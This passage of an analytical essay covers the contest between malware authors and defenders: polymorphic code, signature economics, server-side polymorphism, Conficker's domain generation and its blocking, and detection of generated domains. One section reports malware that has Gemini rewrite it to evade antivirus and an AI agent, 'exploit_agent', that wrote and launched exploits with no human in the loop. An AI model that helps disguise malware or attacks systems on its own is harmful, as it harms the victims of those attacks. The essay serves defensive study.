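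The detector looks for behaviour typical of a decryptor, which has to determine its own address in memory and then read the encrypted bytes that arrived with it. This behaviour stays the same when the code's bytes change, and it can reveal an attack from a single copy. The detector can't flag everything that runs, because 248 of the 256 possible byte values can begin an instruction on the processors in question, so harmless data often looks like a long stretch of code. The emulator doesn't need to imitate the victim's operating system, because decryption is only a calculation.

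*Generic Detection of Code Injection Attacks using Network-level Emulation* (Polychronakis, 2009) describes a later version, Nemu, which could also recognise several kinds of unencrypted shellcode. Nemu ran in several working networks for more than a year and detected over 1.2 million attacks, with no reported false positives. Polychronakis sorted the captured payloads into 41 types, so the attackers seem to have reused a fairly small amount of code.

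Nemu cannot detect an attack that doesn't inject machine code, such as one that uses a stolen password. The limitations Polychronakis lists also include code designed to evade emulation, shellcode that depends on the contents of the victim's memory, and data that an application transforms after receiving it. His deployment gives good evidence on false alarms but much less on missed attacks, because nobody has a complete list of the attacks that reach a working network.

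## What a variant costs and what a signature costs

The attackers that Nemu observed reused a small amount of code, probably because it still worked. Attackers have little reason to make a new variant until defenders block the existing ones. Defenders can keep up with new variants only if they can make signatures with reasonable effort and distribute them in time. In the 1990s they usually could. By 2009 attackers could give each victim a different file, and one antivirus company was adding almost eight thousand signatures a day.

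### A simple model

The model below doesn't come from the literature, and its prices are invented. Suppose that each variant costs the attacker *a*, and that a signature costs the defender *d* and covers *k* of the variants the attacker releases. The defender then pays

*d*/*k*

per variant, which is less than the attacker pays if *k* is greater than *d*/*a*.

A hash covers a single file, so *k* = 1. With generic decryption, a signature for the constant body of a polymorphic virus covers every variant its mutation engine produces, so *k* can be very large.

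| | Hash | Signature for the decrypted body |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the signature, *d* | 1 cent | $500 |
| Variants covered, *k* | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Defender's cost per variant, *d*/*k* | 1 cent | 0.05 cents |
| Attacker's cost per variant, *a* | 0.1 cents | 0.1 cents |

The analyst's signature costs 50,000 times as much as a hash but is 20 times cheaper per variant. The saving per variant depends on how many variants the attacker releases, not on how many the engine could produce. If the attacker stopped after 100, hashes for all of them would cost $1, compared with $500 for the signature.

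A defender who pays more per variant than the attacker doesn't necessarily lose. One signature protects all of an antivirus company's customers, and the attacker still needs each variant to earn more than it costs.

The signature also has to arrive in time. Suppose that the attacker uses a variant at a steady rate for a time *v*, and that the signature reaches customers after a delay *t*. The share of attacks it can stop is at most

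1 − *t*/*v*,

or nothing if *t* is longer than *v*. It is "at most" because some customers will update late. If a signature takes four hours and the attacker uses the variant for 30 days, the signature can stop 99.4 percent of the attacks. If the attacker uses the variant for five hours, the share falls to 20 percent.

With hashes, the delay starts again for every variant. Suppose an attacker replaces the variant every hour for 30 days. The defender issues 720 hashes, each four hours after its variant appeared, and they stop nothing, however easy they were to produce. A single signature for the constant body, issued after the same four hours, stops 99.4 percent of the variants, because it also covers those that don't exist yet. The signature's usefulness depends on how long the attacker keeps using that body.

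### When engines were expensive

Nachenberg wrote in 1997 that virus writers often spent weeks or even months on an elaborate mutation engine, and that an analyst with generic decryption could detect the resulting viruses in minutes or hours. Some of these engines could generate "billions of billions of billions" of decryptors, but the number of variants hardly affects the comparison if one signature covers them all. Suppose the engine takes *F* hours to build and the signature takes *d* hours to write, and ignore the small effort of running the engine. For *N* variants, the attacker spends *F*/*N* hours on each and the defender spends *d*/*N*, so the ratio is *F*/*d* whatever *N* is. If the engine took eight weeks of full-time work, or 320 hours, and the signature took two hours, the attacker worked 160 times as long as the defender.

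With hashes, the result would depend on *N*. If each hash took a person one minute, the defender would have worked 320 hours after 19,200 variants and would fall further behind with every new one.

Before generic decryption, the effort required of virus writers and antivirus companies was much closer, because writing a detector by hand could take days or months. Nachenberg recalls that many companies couldn't spare engineers to work on polymorphic viruses. His comparison leaves out the work of building the emulator, but a company could spread that work over every virus it would need to detect.

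The slow spread of viruses also helped defenders. Most infections came late, so even a signature that took a month to reach customers might arrive before most of the damage. The formula assumes a steady rate of attacks, so it understates how much a signature could still achieve.

### Keeping the engine away from defenders

Nachenberg's comparison assumes that the analyst has a sample containing the whole virus. A virus had to carry its mutation engine because it copied itself from machine to machine without its author's help. A Trojan, a malicious program that doesn't copy itself, doesn't need to carry one, because the attacker delivers it by email or from a website and can vary it before sending it. In the second half of 2007, Trojans made up 71 percent of the volume of the 50 most common malicious programs, according to Symantec (2008). A year later, Symantec (2009) described the web as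 the main route for malicious activity. Most web attacks reached their victims through legitimate sites that attackers had broken into.

Packers made it easy to vary a Trojan. A packer compresses or encrypts a finished program and adds a routine that restores it when it starts. This can disguise any program, even one without the built-in disguising code that a polymorphic virus needed. The attacker doesn't need to understand the program or have its source code, and packing an old Trojan with different settings produces a file with a new hash. A scanner can often unpack the file in an emulator, but a packer can use the same tricks against emulators as a virus. Flagging every packed file would catch harmless software too.

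Server-side polymorphism removed the engine from the sample altogether:

1. The attacker keeps the original program and the mutation engine on a server.
2. A victim's computer requests the file, for example because someone has opened a link in an email.
3. The server generates a new variant and sends it.
4. When scanners begin to detect these variants, the attacker changes the engine.

In the notepad example, the infected pad no longer contains instructions for rewording itself. Instead, a print shop rewords each pad before mailing it. Analysts can collect any number of pads without seeing the shop's rules, which may change the next day.

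As a result, defenders lost an advantage they had against MtE and its successors, whose samples included the engine. Without the engine, they can't carry out Stolz's plan for proving a scanner reliable. They have to compare variants instead, which shows only what has stayed constant so far. The attacker can also run each batch through popular scanners and release only the files they miss.

Symantec names as an example Bredolab, a Trojan that was the third most common new malicious code family of 2009. It arrived through spam and compromised web pages, used server-side polymorphism and encrypted its communications. Once installed, it downloaded whatever other malware its operators chose. Symantec thought this flexibility made it popular with criminals.

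Attackers no longer had to build such tools themselves. Criminals sold Zeus, a kit for making Trojans that steal banking details, on underground forums. Symantec considered it simple enough for novices to use. The kit's author spent the equivalent of *F* once, and each buyer paid only a fraction of it.

### Millions of signatures

Symantec published yearly counts of the malicious code it had to deal with and revised them between editions of its report.

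| Year | Published in 2009 | Published in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 20,547 | 20,254 |
| 2003 | 18,827 | 19,159 |
| 2004 | 69,107 | 74,981 |
| 2005 | 113,025 | 113,081 |
| 2006 | 140,690 | 167,069 |
| 2007 | 624,267 | 708,742 |
| 2008 | 1,656,227 | 1,691,323 |
| 2009 | | 2,895,802 |

The 2009 edition calls these "new malicious code threats". The 2010 edition and Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec report observes surge in malicious code for 2008* call them signatures. Widman (2008) reported the first figure for 2007, 711,912, in *Symantec Tallies More Than 1 Million Malware Threats*.

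These revisions barely affect the trend. More than 60 percent of everything Symantec had counted by the end of 2008 dated from that year. In 2009 it added about 7,900 signatures a day, or one every 11 seconds. People can't write signatures that fast, so software must have generated most of them. In 1992, Bontchev had doubted that more than a few producers could keep up with 100 new viruses a month.

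The number of signatures a company needs is roughly *N*/*k*, where *N* is the number of variants and *k* is the number that an average signature covers. The yearly total grew about 140-fold between 2002 and 2009. The totals don't show whether attackers released 140 times as many variants or the average signature covered fewer of them. They also don't measure the number of attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Symantec's signatures helped block more than 245 million attempted attacks a month in 2008. That is about 94 a month for each of the 2.6 million signatures that existed at the end of the year, though a few common programs probably accounted for most of the attempts.

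Later figures are based on hashes. In the 2015 edition of its yearly report on security incidents, Verizon, an American telecommunications company, found that 70 to 90 percent of malware samples were unique to a single organisation. Unit 42's *2015 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR)* explains that Verizon compared the samples byte for byte, so a difference of one byte made a sample unique. Sharing their hashes, as Paine recommends, would have protected no other organisation.

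Verizon's *2016 Data Breach Investigations Report* compared 40 million records of malware from several contributors. Only about 20,000 of almost 3.8 million different hashes, or 0.5 percent, appeared at more than one organisation. In one of the larger datasets, 99 percent of hashes were seen for 58 seconds or less.

Verizon's 58-second figure comes from the time between the first and last sighting of each hash, and most of the malware appeared only once. A file with one sighting has a measured lifetime of zero, even if the attacker also sent it to a thousand computers that nobody was monitoring. The figure is good evidence that a hash rarely helped the same observers a second time, but much weaker evidence of how long attackers used their files. It therefore does not establish that *v* is 58 seconds, or that a hash arriving after a minute would be useless.

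### New hashes are not new malware

A malware family is a group of variants with a common origin. If a server gives each of 10,000 visitors a different copy of one Trojan, it creates 10,000 new hashes, but all the copies belong to the same family.

Symantec's malware figures for the second half of 2007 vary widely with what is counted. The company received reports of 499,811 new threats, 136 percent more than in the first half of the year, but the number of malicious code samples it documented fell from 1,509 to 1,032. Widman reports a different count, in which 65 percent of nearly 55,000 new applications, or about 36,000, were malicious. The documented samples aren't a count of families, and their number may have fallen because analysts had less time. Still, the decline is hard to reconcile with half a million independently written programs. Symantec later suggested that attackers were relying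 on fewer, more successful Trojans, such as Bredolab.

A unique hash isn't a sign of a targeted attack. Verizon points this out, having found that unique hashes are normal for ordinary malware.

The companies that publish such figures often have something to sell. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which contributed data to Verizon's 2015 report. In its article, Unit 42 endorsed the report's statement that "Signatures alone are dead" and recommended preventing malware "based on payload, not signature", the kind of protection that companies like Palo Alto Networks offer. After presenting its counts, Symantec likewise recommended adding behavioural and reputation-based detection, which it sold.

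The counts are probably sound, since different companies found the same pattern. Unit 42's conclusion is weaker, because it holds for hashes but not for every kind of signature. Unit 42 writes that slight alterations to one piece of malware could yield an endless stream of variants, all of which would evade traditional signatures. But a signature for a passage that the alterations leave unchanged, or that reappears when the program unpacks itself, would still match. Verizon's percentages measure the share of files that had *k* = 1 for a hash, and a better signature might have covered thousands of those files.

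### What defenders did instead

Antivirus companies tried to shorten the delay *t* with cloud lookup. The scanner sends a file's hash to the company's server instead of checking it only against a list stored on the computer. A new entry protects every connected customer immediately, and nobody has to download millions of hashes. But someone must still establish that the file is malicious before adding the entry. If only one computer ever receives the file, the entry protects nobody because it arrives after that computer has been exposed.

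The same server can learn how many computers have each file, which makes rarity a warning sign. A popular word processor is identical on millions of machines, whereas a file from a polymorphic server may exist on only one. If an attacker sends the same file to 10,000 victims, its hash can protect many of them. The attacker can avoid this by sending each victim a different file, but then every file is rare enough to look suspicious.

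Symantec gathered data from more than 133 million systems, and its reputation-based detection distrusted rare files. About 57 percent of the threats this detection stopped in 2009 were singletons, files with only one known copy. Because such a system mainly stops rare files, the figure doesn't mean that 57 percent of all malware was unique.

Harmless files can be rare too. Suppose each computer has two harmless files that exist nowhere else, such as a program its owner compiled, and one computer in 1,000 has a unique malicious file. There are then 2,000 unique harmless files for every unique malicious one. Reputation systems therefore have to combine rarity with other evidence, such as a file's age, where it came from and whether a known publisher signed it.

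Learned classifiers are meant to achieve a larger *k*. A classifier scores a file on measurable features, such as which system functions it uses and how random its bytes look, and flags the file if the total passes a threshold. It learns how much weight to give each feature by training on large collections of harmless and malicious files. It may recognise many variants that nobody has seen, but no one can list which ones, and the attacker can keep generating variants until one scores below the threshold.

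Suppose that a classifier catches 99 percent of an engine's variants, and that the attacker can test them in advance. On average, the attacker needs 100 attempts to find one that gets through. If each attempt costs 0.1 cents, the classifier raises the cost of a usable variant from 0.1 cents to 10 cents. That would make the attack unprofitable for someone who needs a new file for each of a million targets worth almost nothing, but it would matter little to someone trying to empty a bank account. The vendor can make testing harder by keeping the classifier on its own server and watching for repeated attempts.

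Behaviour monitoring tracks what a program does on the user's computer. Malware varied much less in its behaviour than in its hashes. An attacker can change every byte of a password-stealing program, but the program still has to obtain the passwords and send them somewhere. In 2009, when Symantec added 2.9 million signatures, 98 percent of the threats to confidential information gave attackers remote access to the machine, 89 percent sent out the user's data and 86 percent recorded keystrokes.

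Such behaviour changes little from one variant to the next, but it isn't unique to malware. Remote support software also lets someone else control the computer, and backup programs also send out the user's data. False alarms of this kind had already hurt the behaviour blockers of the early 1990s. Monitoring also begins only when the program runs, so a password may be stolen before the alarm. Symantec recommended these methods as a complement to signatures, which still stop reused malware with little effort.

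### Malware that asks a language model to rewrite it

Language models give attackers another kind of mutation engine. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2025) reported that attackers had begun to deploy malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. One example, PROMPTFLUX, uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its script every hour to evade antivirus programs, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

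Not all of this malware was in effective use. Digital Watch's *Google flags adaptive malware that rewrites itself with AI* describes PROMPTFLUX as experimental. APT28, a hacking group linked to Russia, used another such program, PROMPTSTEAL, but that alone doesn't show that the language model helped the program avoid detection. Decipher's *Google* (2025) calls the capabilities of both programs "still nascent".

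An hourly rewrite is enough to defeat most hashes, but a polymorphic server is faster because it produces a new file for every download. A language model might have more effect on *k*. An ordinary mutation engine follows fixed rules, and an analyst with enough samples can often infer some of them. A language model can reorganise a whole program in ways nobody specified, so a signature taken from earlier versions may cover few later ones.

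PROMPTFLUX has to contact Gemini for every rewrite, which gives defenders a fixed behaviour to look for and allows Google to refuse the requests. As with server-side polymorphism, analysts can't examine the engine, but here the attacker doesn't control it either. A rewrite can also break the program. If the program rewrites itself every hour, each version is based on the previous one, and each rewrite has a 2 percent chance of failing, about 62 percent of copies still work after a day and 3 percent after a week. An attacker with a polymorphic server can test each variant before sending it out, whereas a program that rewrites itself on a victim's machine has to skip that test or carry the tools to run it.

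A year later, attackers were using language models much more effectively, but mainly to work faster. In November 2026 Google described attackers who automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time" (Help Net Security, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026). The evidence came from an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent, which compared the code of web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw the patch had fixed, and then wrote and launched an attack on it. The server also held data stolen from victims, but Google didn't disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, 2026).

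Google also found attackers using several openly available AI frameworks for security testing. These "trade stealth for velocity" and are easier to catch because they leave traces in network traffic and code, though Google expects them to become stealthier. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told Matthews that attackers were mostly still going after known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a much larger scale. His description fits a fall in *t* and *a* for attacks on unpatched software better than a breakthrough in disguising malware.

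Here, the attacker needs less time after a patch comes out to produce a working attack on people who haven't installed it.

Some attackers don't pay for the language models they use. Help Net Security reports that in 2026 criminals broke into companies' cloud accounts and ran up AI charges, in some cases more than $100,000 in a single day. One botnet, a network of hijacked computers, made millions of calls to language models in about 24 hours before the account owner's credentials were revoked. Criminals resell this stolen access, so the victim bears much of the cost *a*.

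Output that takes little effort to produce can create a lot of work for defenders even when it fails. After patches for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did nothing appeared online, and security researchers had to check each one.

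## Conficker and the blocking of generated domain names

Even if an attacker gives every victim a different file, all the infected machines may still need to contact the same server for instructions. Blocking that server's domain name can then disable thousands of variants at once. Older botnets relied on a few dozen fixed domains, which defenders gradually learned to block, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security. Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009) calls such a fixed meeting place the botnet's weakest link.

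A domain generation algorithm (DGA) replaces a fixed domain name with a new list of names every day. Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008, used one. Defenders tried to block every name it could generate, which eventually meant 50,000 a day.

### How a DGA works

A toy version adds the day to the month, multiplies the sum by 7, adds 5 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 26. The remainder stands for a letter, with A as 0, and repeating the multiplication, addition and division on it gives the next letter. On 1 April the starting sum is 5, and the first eight letters are O, Z, Y, R, U, P, G and V. If each name has four letters, the day's first two names are `ozyr.example` and `upgv.example`. On 2 April they are `vwda.example` and `fozy.example`. Two people who know the rule will get the same names for any date without communicating.

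A botnet uses such a rule as follows:

1. Each infected machine finds out the date. Conficker asked popular websites such as Google and Yahoo, so it didn't depend on the machine's own clock.
2. The machine turns the date into a seed, the starting number for a pseudo-random number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so all machines with the same version of the malware get the same list of names.
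3. The operator computes the list in advance, registers one of the names and connects it to a server.
4. The machines try names from the list until they reach the server, and then download what it offers.

The operator can abandon the name the next day, so blocking it afterwards achieves little. If *L*(*d*) is the list for day *d* and *B* is the set of names that defenders have blocked, the operator is shut out only if

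every name in *L*(*d*) is in *B*, for every day *d*.

This has to hold for as long as any machines remain infected.

Defenders could also register a generated name and count the infected machines that contacted it. They couldn't use it to send those machines an instruction to remove the malware, because Conficker accepted only files digitally signed with a private key that only its operators had.

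Conficker was not the first malware to generate its domain names; the botnets Srizbi, Kraken and Torpig also did. After Srizbi lost its control servers in late 2008, the security firm FireEye registered the generated names before the operators could, for about two weeks. FireEye couldn't afford to continue, and the operators regained control.

### The first 500 names a day

Conficker exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched about four weeks before the worm appeared, but many people hadn't installed the patch. Version A generated 250 domain names a day under five top-level domains (`.com`, `.net`, `.org`, `.info` and `.biz`) and tried them every three hours. Version B followed in late December. It used a different list of 250 names, added three top-level domains and tried the names every two hours.

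Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran reported in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* that by early February 2009, fewer than 1 million internet addresses showed active infections with version A and fewer than 3 million with version B. They thought the figures in the press were probably too high.

The security company Support Intelligence began registering 500 Conficker names a day at its own expense. Piscitello (2010) doesn't say in *Conficker Summary and Review* how much it spent, but at an assumed $7 a name, it would have paid $3,500 a day, or about $1.3 million a year. Conficker's operators needed to spend only $7 to register a name the company had missed. Other companies contributed money, but Neustar, which ran `.biz`, concluded that the arrangement couldn't last.

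Defenders could avoid buying the names by persuading the registries, which run top-level domains, to withhold them. Neustar asked ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, to waive its registration fees. ICANN had never received such a request, but agreed. Only three companies ran the five top-level domains that version A used, so a few people could arrange most of the blocking. They met in Atlanta on 3 February with ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI and several researchers. The researchers would compute the daily lists of names for the registries to block. China's registry, which some had expected to be difficult, agreed soon afterwards.

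The coalition became known as the Conficker Working Group. When it went public on 12 February, it had already secured every Conficker name for the next ten days. The group directed the names to sinkholes, servers that recorded which machines tried to make contact. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of those responsible.

### Version C

In early March a member of the Working Group found a new version on a honeypot, a computer set up to attract malware. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) calls this version D, but most other accounts call it C. The new version would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *Conficker C Analysis*, suggest that the longer list may have been "a direct retort" to the group.

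The names used 110 top-level domains, although some accounts say 116 and The Rendon Group gives both figures. The list that Porras and colleagues extracted from the worm has 116 suffixes, but six top-level domains appear in it twice. For example, `.ag` and `.com.ag` both belong to Antigua and Barbuda.

Each machine with version C tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, chosen at random, and tried them once a day. A single registered name would therefore reach

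500 / 50,000 = 1 percent

of the machines in a day. If the operators registered *r* names, a machine would miss all of them with a probability of about 0.99^*r*, so the share reached would be about

1 − 0.99^*r*.

| Names registered for one day | Share of machines reached |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 250 | 92% |
| 500 | 99% |

These figures assume that every machine is online and can complete its attempts. Symantec notes that real results would vary. It also estimates that patient operators could reach a third of the machines within a month by using one new name a day, but the formula gives 26 percent after 30 days and a third after 40.

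Reaching fewer machines per name had an advantage for the operators, because three million machines contacting one server could have overwhelmed it. With version C, about 30,000 of them would contact any single name.

A single missed name now exposed 1 percent of the machines in a day instead of potentially all of them, but defenders had 200 times as many names to block. To keep the operators from reaching more than 1 percent of the machines, defenders could miss only one of the 50,000 names. Blocking 99 percent of the list would have been almost useless, because the operators could reach nearly every machine through the remaining 500 names.

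Registering the whole list at $7 a name would have cost $350,000 a day, compared with $483 for the 69 names that reach half the machines. The Working Group could afford to compete only because the registries could block names without selling them.

### Blocking names in advance

Defenders could block the domains because the algorithm was deterministic, and anyone who had it could compute the list for any future date. Every infected machine had to carry the algorithm, so defenders could extract it from a sample, as they had once extracted mutation engines from polymorphic viruses. They could not have done this with server-side polymorphism, which keeps the generator on the attacker's server.

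To block Conficker's domain names, defenders had to reproduce its name-generating algorithm exactly. Leder and Werner (2009) describe in *Know Your Enemy* how their copy of the generator went wrong after a few hundred calculations because it rounded logarithms slightly differently from Windows. The difference changed a single bit, but each result depended on the one before, so every name after that point would have been wrong.

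Defenders also had some warning, because version C contained the date on which it would start using the new list. Porras and colleagues published a first analysis on 8 March, which left a little over three weeks. Several members of the Working Group told The Rendon Group that an analysis that took six months would have come far too late.

The number of organisations was a bigger problem than the number of names. Spread evenly over 116 suffixes, 50,000 names come to about 431 per suffix per day, which a registry can block automatically. But ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency response with so many national registries. Its contact details were sometimes outdated, and one registry thought that ICANN was threatening it. Piscitello reports that some registries refused to block names without a court order. Because the list changed daily, a one-day delay in obtaining an order could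 leave names unblocked.

The Rendon Group writes that the Conficker Working Group blocked all the names on 1 April, but also that a few registries considered the blocking contrary to their countries' rules. If just one suffix had remained open, the operators could have registered its 431 names and reached almost 99 percent of the machines. Defenders could sometimes close such a gap by registering the names themselves. Leder and Werner found that someone had done so for every unassigned Conficker name under `.to`, `.as`, `.cl` and `.com.mx`. The claim of complete blocking may be true, but the fact that nothing happened on 1 April doesn't establish it, since the working group had not expected an attack on a day when everyone was watching.

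### Names that already had owners

Conficker sometimes generated a domain name that someone already owned. Sophos, a security company, noticed that on 13 March 2009 versions A and B would contact a domain owned by Southwest Airlines. Traffic from millions of infected machines might have slowed the airline's website or made it unreachable. Southwest redirected the domain to one of the Working Group's sinkholes before that happened.

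Version C made such collisions much more common because its names could be as short as four letters. There are only 26^4 = 456,976 four-letter names under any suffix, compared with about 209 billion eight-letter ones, so a random short name is far more likely to be taken. Leder and Werner calculated that 150 to 200 names a day would collide with existing domains in April. That is less than half a percent of the list, but defenders couldn't block these names automatically without shutting down legitimate websites, or ignore them, because Conficker's operators might have registered some.

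The working group therefore had to investigate each collision. Surprisingly often, the site was spreading unrelated malware or spam, and the registry took it down. In a few cases the working group shut down a legitimate site by mistake and restored it after the owner complained. The Rendon Group considers the number of errors low for such a rushed operation, but acknowledges that some might question the working group's authority to take down websites without regulatory oversight.

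### Updates that got through

Before version C began using its own list, its operators had to get it onto machines running earlier versions. It reached nearly a million of them, despite the Working Group's efforts. Porras and colleagues believe that most received it through the generated domain names, which defenders had reportedly blocked.

The Rendon Group attributes the upgrades mainly to human error. It describes two names that the Conficker Working Group failed to register, on 10 and 17 March, but elsewhere gives the number as three. The two dated mistakes can't explain all the upgrades, because machines were already upgrading on 5 March. Between the working group's public announcement and 17 March, versions A and B generated about 17,000 names. If defenders missed only three, they blocked more than 99.98 percent and still lost control of a large part of the botnet.

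Version C could also update without domain names. *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) describes how infected machines scanned the internet for each other and passed new code directly between them. This peer-to-peer network had no central server to block. The operators could also combine the two methods by using a registered domain name to update 1 percent of the machines, which could then pass the file to the rest.

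The peer-to-peer channel proved more useful to the operators than the 50,000 names. About a week after 1 April, they used it to distribute version E, which installed a spam-sending program and fake antivirus software designed to frighten people into paying. Version E removed itself on 3 May and left version C in place. Some members of the Working Group suspected that the long list had been a "red herring" to keep defenders busy. It could also have been a backup, and nobody outside the operation knows what its operators intended.

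### How well the blocking worked

Members of the Working Group think their greatest success was keeping the operators from controlling the botnet, and their greatest failure was not cleaning up infected machines. The Rendon Group based its account on interviews with 15 members, who also reviewed the draft, so the account is largely a self-assessment.

The claim that blocking succeeded is strongest for versions A and B. Millions of machines still had them, and there is no sign that the operators managed to send those machines anything apart from the upgrades in March. The claim is weaker for version C, because the operators used the peer-to-peer channel to update the machines that had it.

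It is also unclear how hard the operators tried. They could have registered names under a suffix that nobody was blocking, or kept looking for mistakes in the lists. Several people who took part thought that a determined author would have found one. The publicity may have scared the operators off, in which case the campaign helped regardless of how many names it blocked. They may also have been satisfied with what they earned from version E. The Working Group made the botnet harder to use, but the outcome doesn't show that its blocking would have stopped someone who kept trying.

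There is clearer evidence that defenders failed to clean up the infected machines. In late October 2009, more than seven million systems were still infected with versions A, B or C, according to Senki's *Conficker Working Group*. Defenders could use the sinkholes to see which internet addresses the infected machines were using, but they still had to get internet providers and owners to act. Many owners didn't install updates, some had pirated copies of Windows, and the worm blocked access to security companies' websites. Version C fell from over a million addresses in April to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December, while the number infected with A and B hardly changed.

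As long as these machines remained infected, the registries had to keep blocking new names every day. Most of the national registries agreed to continue until the end of 2009, but some later stopped cooperating against version C. They complained about the cost of blocking names and investigating collisions, which ICANN's fee waivers didn't cover. ICANN has since created a formal procedure for registries to request such waivers in an emergency. But Piscitello concludes that blocking names at the registries "does not scale", because malware authors can always add more names and spread them over more top-level domains.

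## Generated domain names after Conficker

After Conficker, generated domain names became a common way to control malware. Of the 40 families that Plohmann (2015) compares in *DGArchive*, 25 first appeared in 2013 or later, and 28 had no other working way to reach their operators. *A Comprehensive Measurement Study of Domain Generating Malware* (Plohmann, Yakdan and colleagues, 2016) rebuilt the algorithms of 43 families and variants from samples and computed in advance the domain names they would generate.

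The 2015 figures cover about 18.5 million names from families other than Conficker, which alone could generate 125 million. Only 115,079 of the 18.5 million, or 0.62 percent, had ever been registered. Plohmann attributes 72.56 percent of those registrations to the takedowns of three botnets. Another 9,646 names had belonged to someone before the malware appeared. That leaves about 22,000, or 0.12 percent of the 18.5 million, for criminals, researchers and everyone else, though the takedown count may include some names that criminals registered before the authorities seized them.

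Different malware families almost never generated the same domain name. Excluding Conficker, Plohmann found only one shared name, `wttttf.net`. Defenders can therefore use a computed list to identify which malware has infected a machine, as well as to block the names.

Whether defenders can compute the list in advance depends on the seed.

| Seed | Families | Names known in advance? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
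| A fixed value | 16 | Yes, and the list never changes | Kraken, TinyBanker |
| The date | 22 | Yes, for any future date | Conficker, Gameover Zeus |
| The date and an outside event | 2 | No | Torpig, Bedep |

Torpig generated domain names using the second character of the most popular search on Twitter, and Bedep used currency exchange rates. Defenders can learn such values only when the operators do. A single letter would have only 26 possible values, so defenders could block the names generated from all of them, but an exchange rate with several decimal places has far too many possible values for that.

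The families also differ in how they build domain names. Thirty-four chose letters or digits by arithmetic, two used the output of a hash function, three joined words from a list, and one rearranged an existing name. Several of the arithmetic generators never produced one letter of the alphabet, apparently because they divided by 25 instead of 26. A given letter would be missing by chance from only about one in 12,000 batches of 20 random 12-letter names, so even this small mistake can help identify a family.

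### Bursts of failed lookups

Because operators register so few names, infected machines have to ask for many that don't exist. Suppose a machine tries a list of *n* names in random order and the operators have registered *r* of them. On average, it will fail

(*n* − *r*)/(*r* + 1)

times before it succeeds. With 1,000 names on the list, that is about 500 failures if one name is registered, 90 if ten are, and 9 if 100 are. The operators can make their machines less conspicuous, but at $7 a name the last option costs $700 for each new list.

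Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues (2012), in *From Throw-Away Traffic to Bots*, built a system called Pleiades that detects these failures without a sample of the malware:

1. Collect a day's failed lookups and record which machine made each one.
2. Group names that have similar lengths, letter frequencies and apparent randomness.
3. Separately, group names that the same machines asked for.
4. Combine the two groupings, which removes many names that are similar only by chance, such as common typing errors.
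5. Discard groups that match a known DGA or resemble popular domains, and report the rest as a possible new DGA.

Pleiades ran for 15 months at a large North American internet provider with more than 2 million client machines a day. It found 12 DGAs that it hadn't been trained on. Six belonged to known malware, and nobody had reported the other six before. On the day of discovery, an average of 32 machines were infected.

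It also raised five false alarms in that time. One came from Google's Chrome browser, which looked up three random-looking names at startup to check whether the internet provider was redirecting failed lookups.

In a separate test, Pleiades assigned each set of ten names to one of four known botnets or to a harmless class. It recognised at least 99 percent of each botnet's sets, with false positive rates of at most 0.2 percent. With five names per set, it recognised 95 to 99 percent, and the false positive rate rose to as much as 1.4 percent. The harmless names in this test were popular domains, which are probably easier to distinguish from a DGA's output than real typing errors are. The five false alarms in 15 months are better evidence that the method is usable, though they don't show how many botnets it missed.

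### Judging one name at a time

A burst of failed domain lookups reveals an infected machine, but only the lookup that succeeds leads to the operators' server. To find that server, a detector has to classify each domain name individually.

Letter statistics are one way to detect generated domain names. `vlbqryjd`, a name from the DirCrypt family, contains pairs such as `bq` and `yj` that rarely occur in ordinary names. *Not all DGAs are Born the Same* (2023) scores a name by how often its short letter sequences occur in well-known harmless domains. In tests on 25 families, combining this score with other simple features of the name worked much better than earlier methods.

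Antonakakis and colleagues trained a separate hidden Markov model for each of six families, using 1,000 of that family's failed names. They then measured what share of the family's other names the model detected at different false positive rates.

| Family | 0.1% false positives | 1% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamital | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Zeus.v3 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| BankPatch | 56.2% | 93.2% | 99.9% |
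| Expiro.Z | 33.0% | 78.2% | 91.8% |
| Shiz | 0% | 21.0% | 96.6% |
| Boonana | 3.8% | 15.6% | 27.7% |

Zeus.v3 was easy to recognize because its names were 33 to 45 characters long. Boonana put a random part in front of one of 59 ordinary domains owned by companies that rent out subdomains, so its names had much less in common.

Even a false positive rate of 1 percent is far too high for a large network. The provider's customers made about 5 million failed lookups a day. If one in 1,000 came from malware and a detector with that false positive rate caught 99 percent of those, it would flag about 4,950 malicious lookups a day along with about 50,000 harmless ones.

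| False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,950 | 49,950 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 4,950 | 4,995 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 4,950 | 500 | 91% |

Counting alarms per machine greatly reduces false reports. About 187,600 machines had at least one failed lookup on an average day. Suppose each made ten harmless failed lookups, the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them, and it reported a machine only after three alarms in a day. If errors were independent, it would wrongly report about one machine every six weeks. An infected machine that tries hundreds of names would easily reach three alarms. But errors often come in groups, as they did with Chrome, which could produce three alarms by starting up.

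Researchers later tried to judge single names more accurately with machine learning. *FANCI* (Schüppen, Teubert and colleagues, 2018) classifies failed lookups by measurable features. A neural classifier instead learns from examples which patterns of characters matter. *Detecting DGA domains with recurrent neural networks and side information* (2018) uses a network that reads a name one character at a time, along with other information about the domain.

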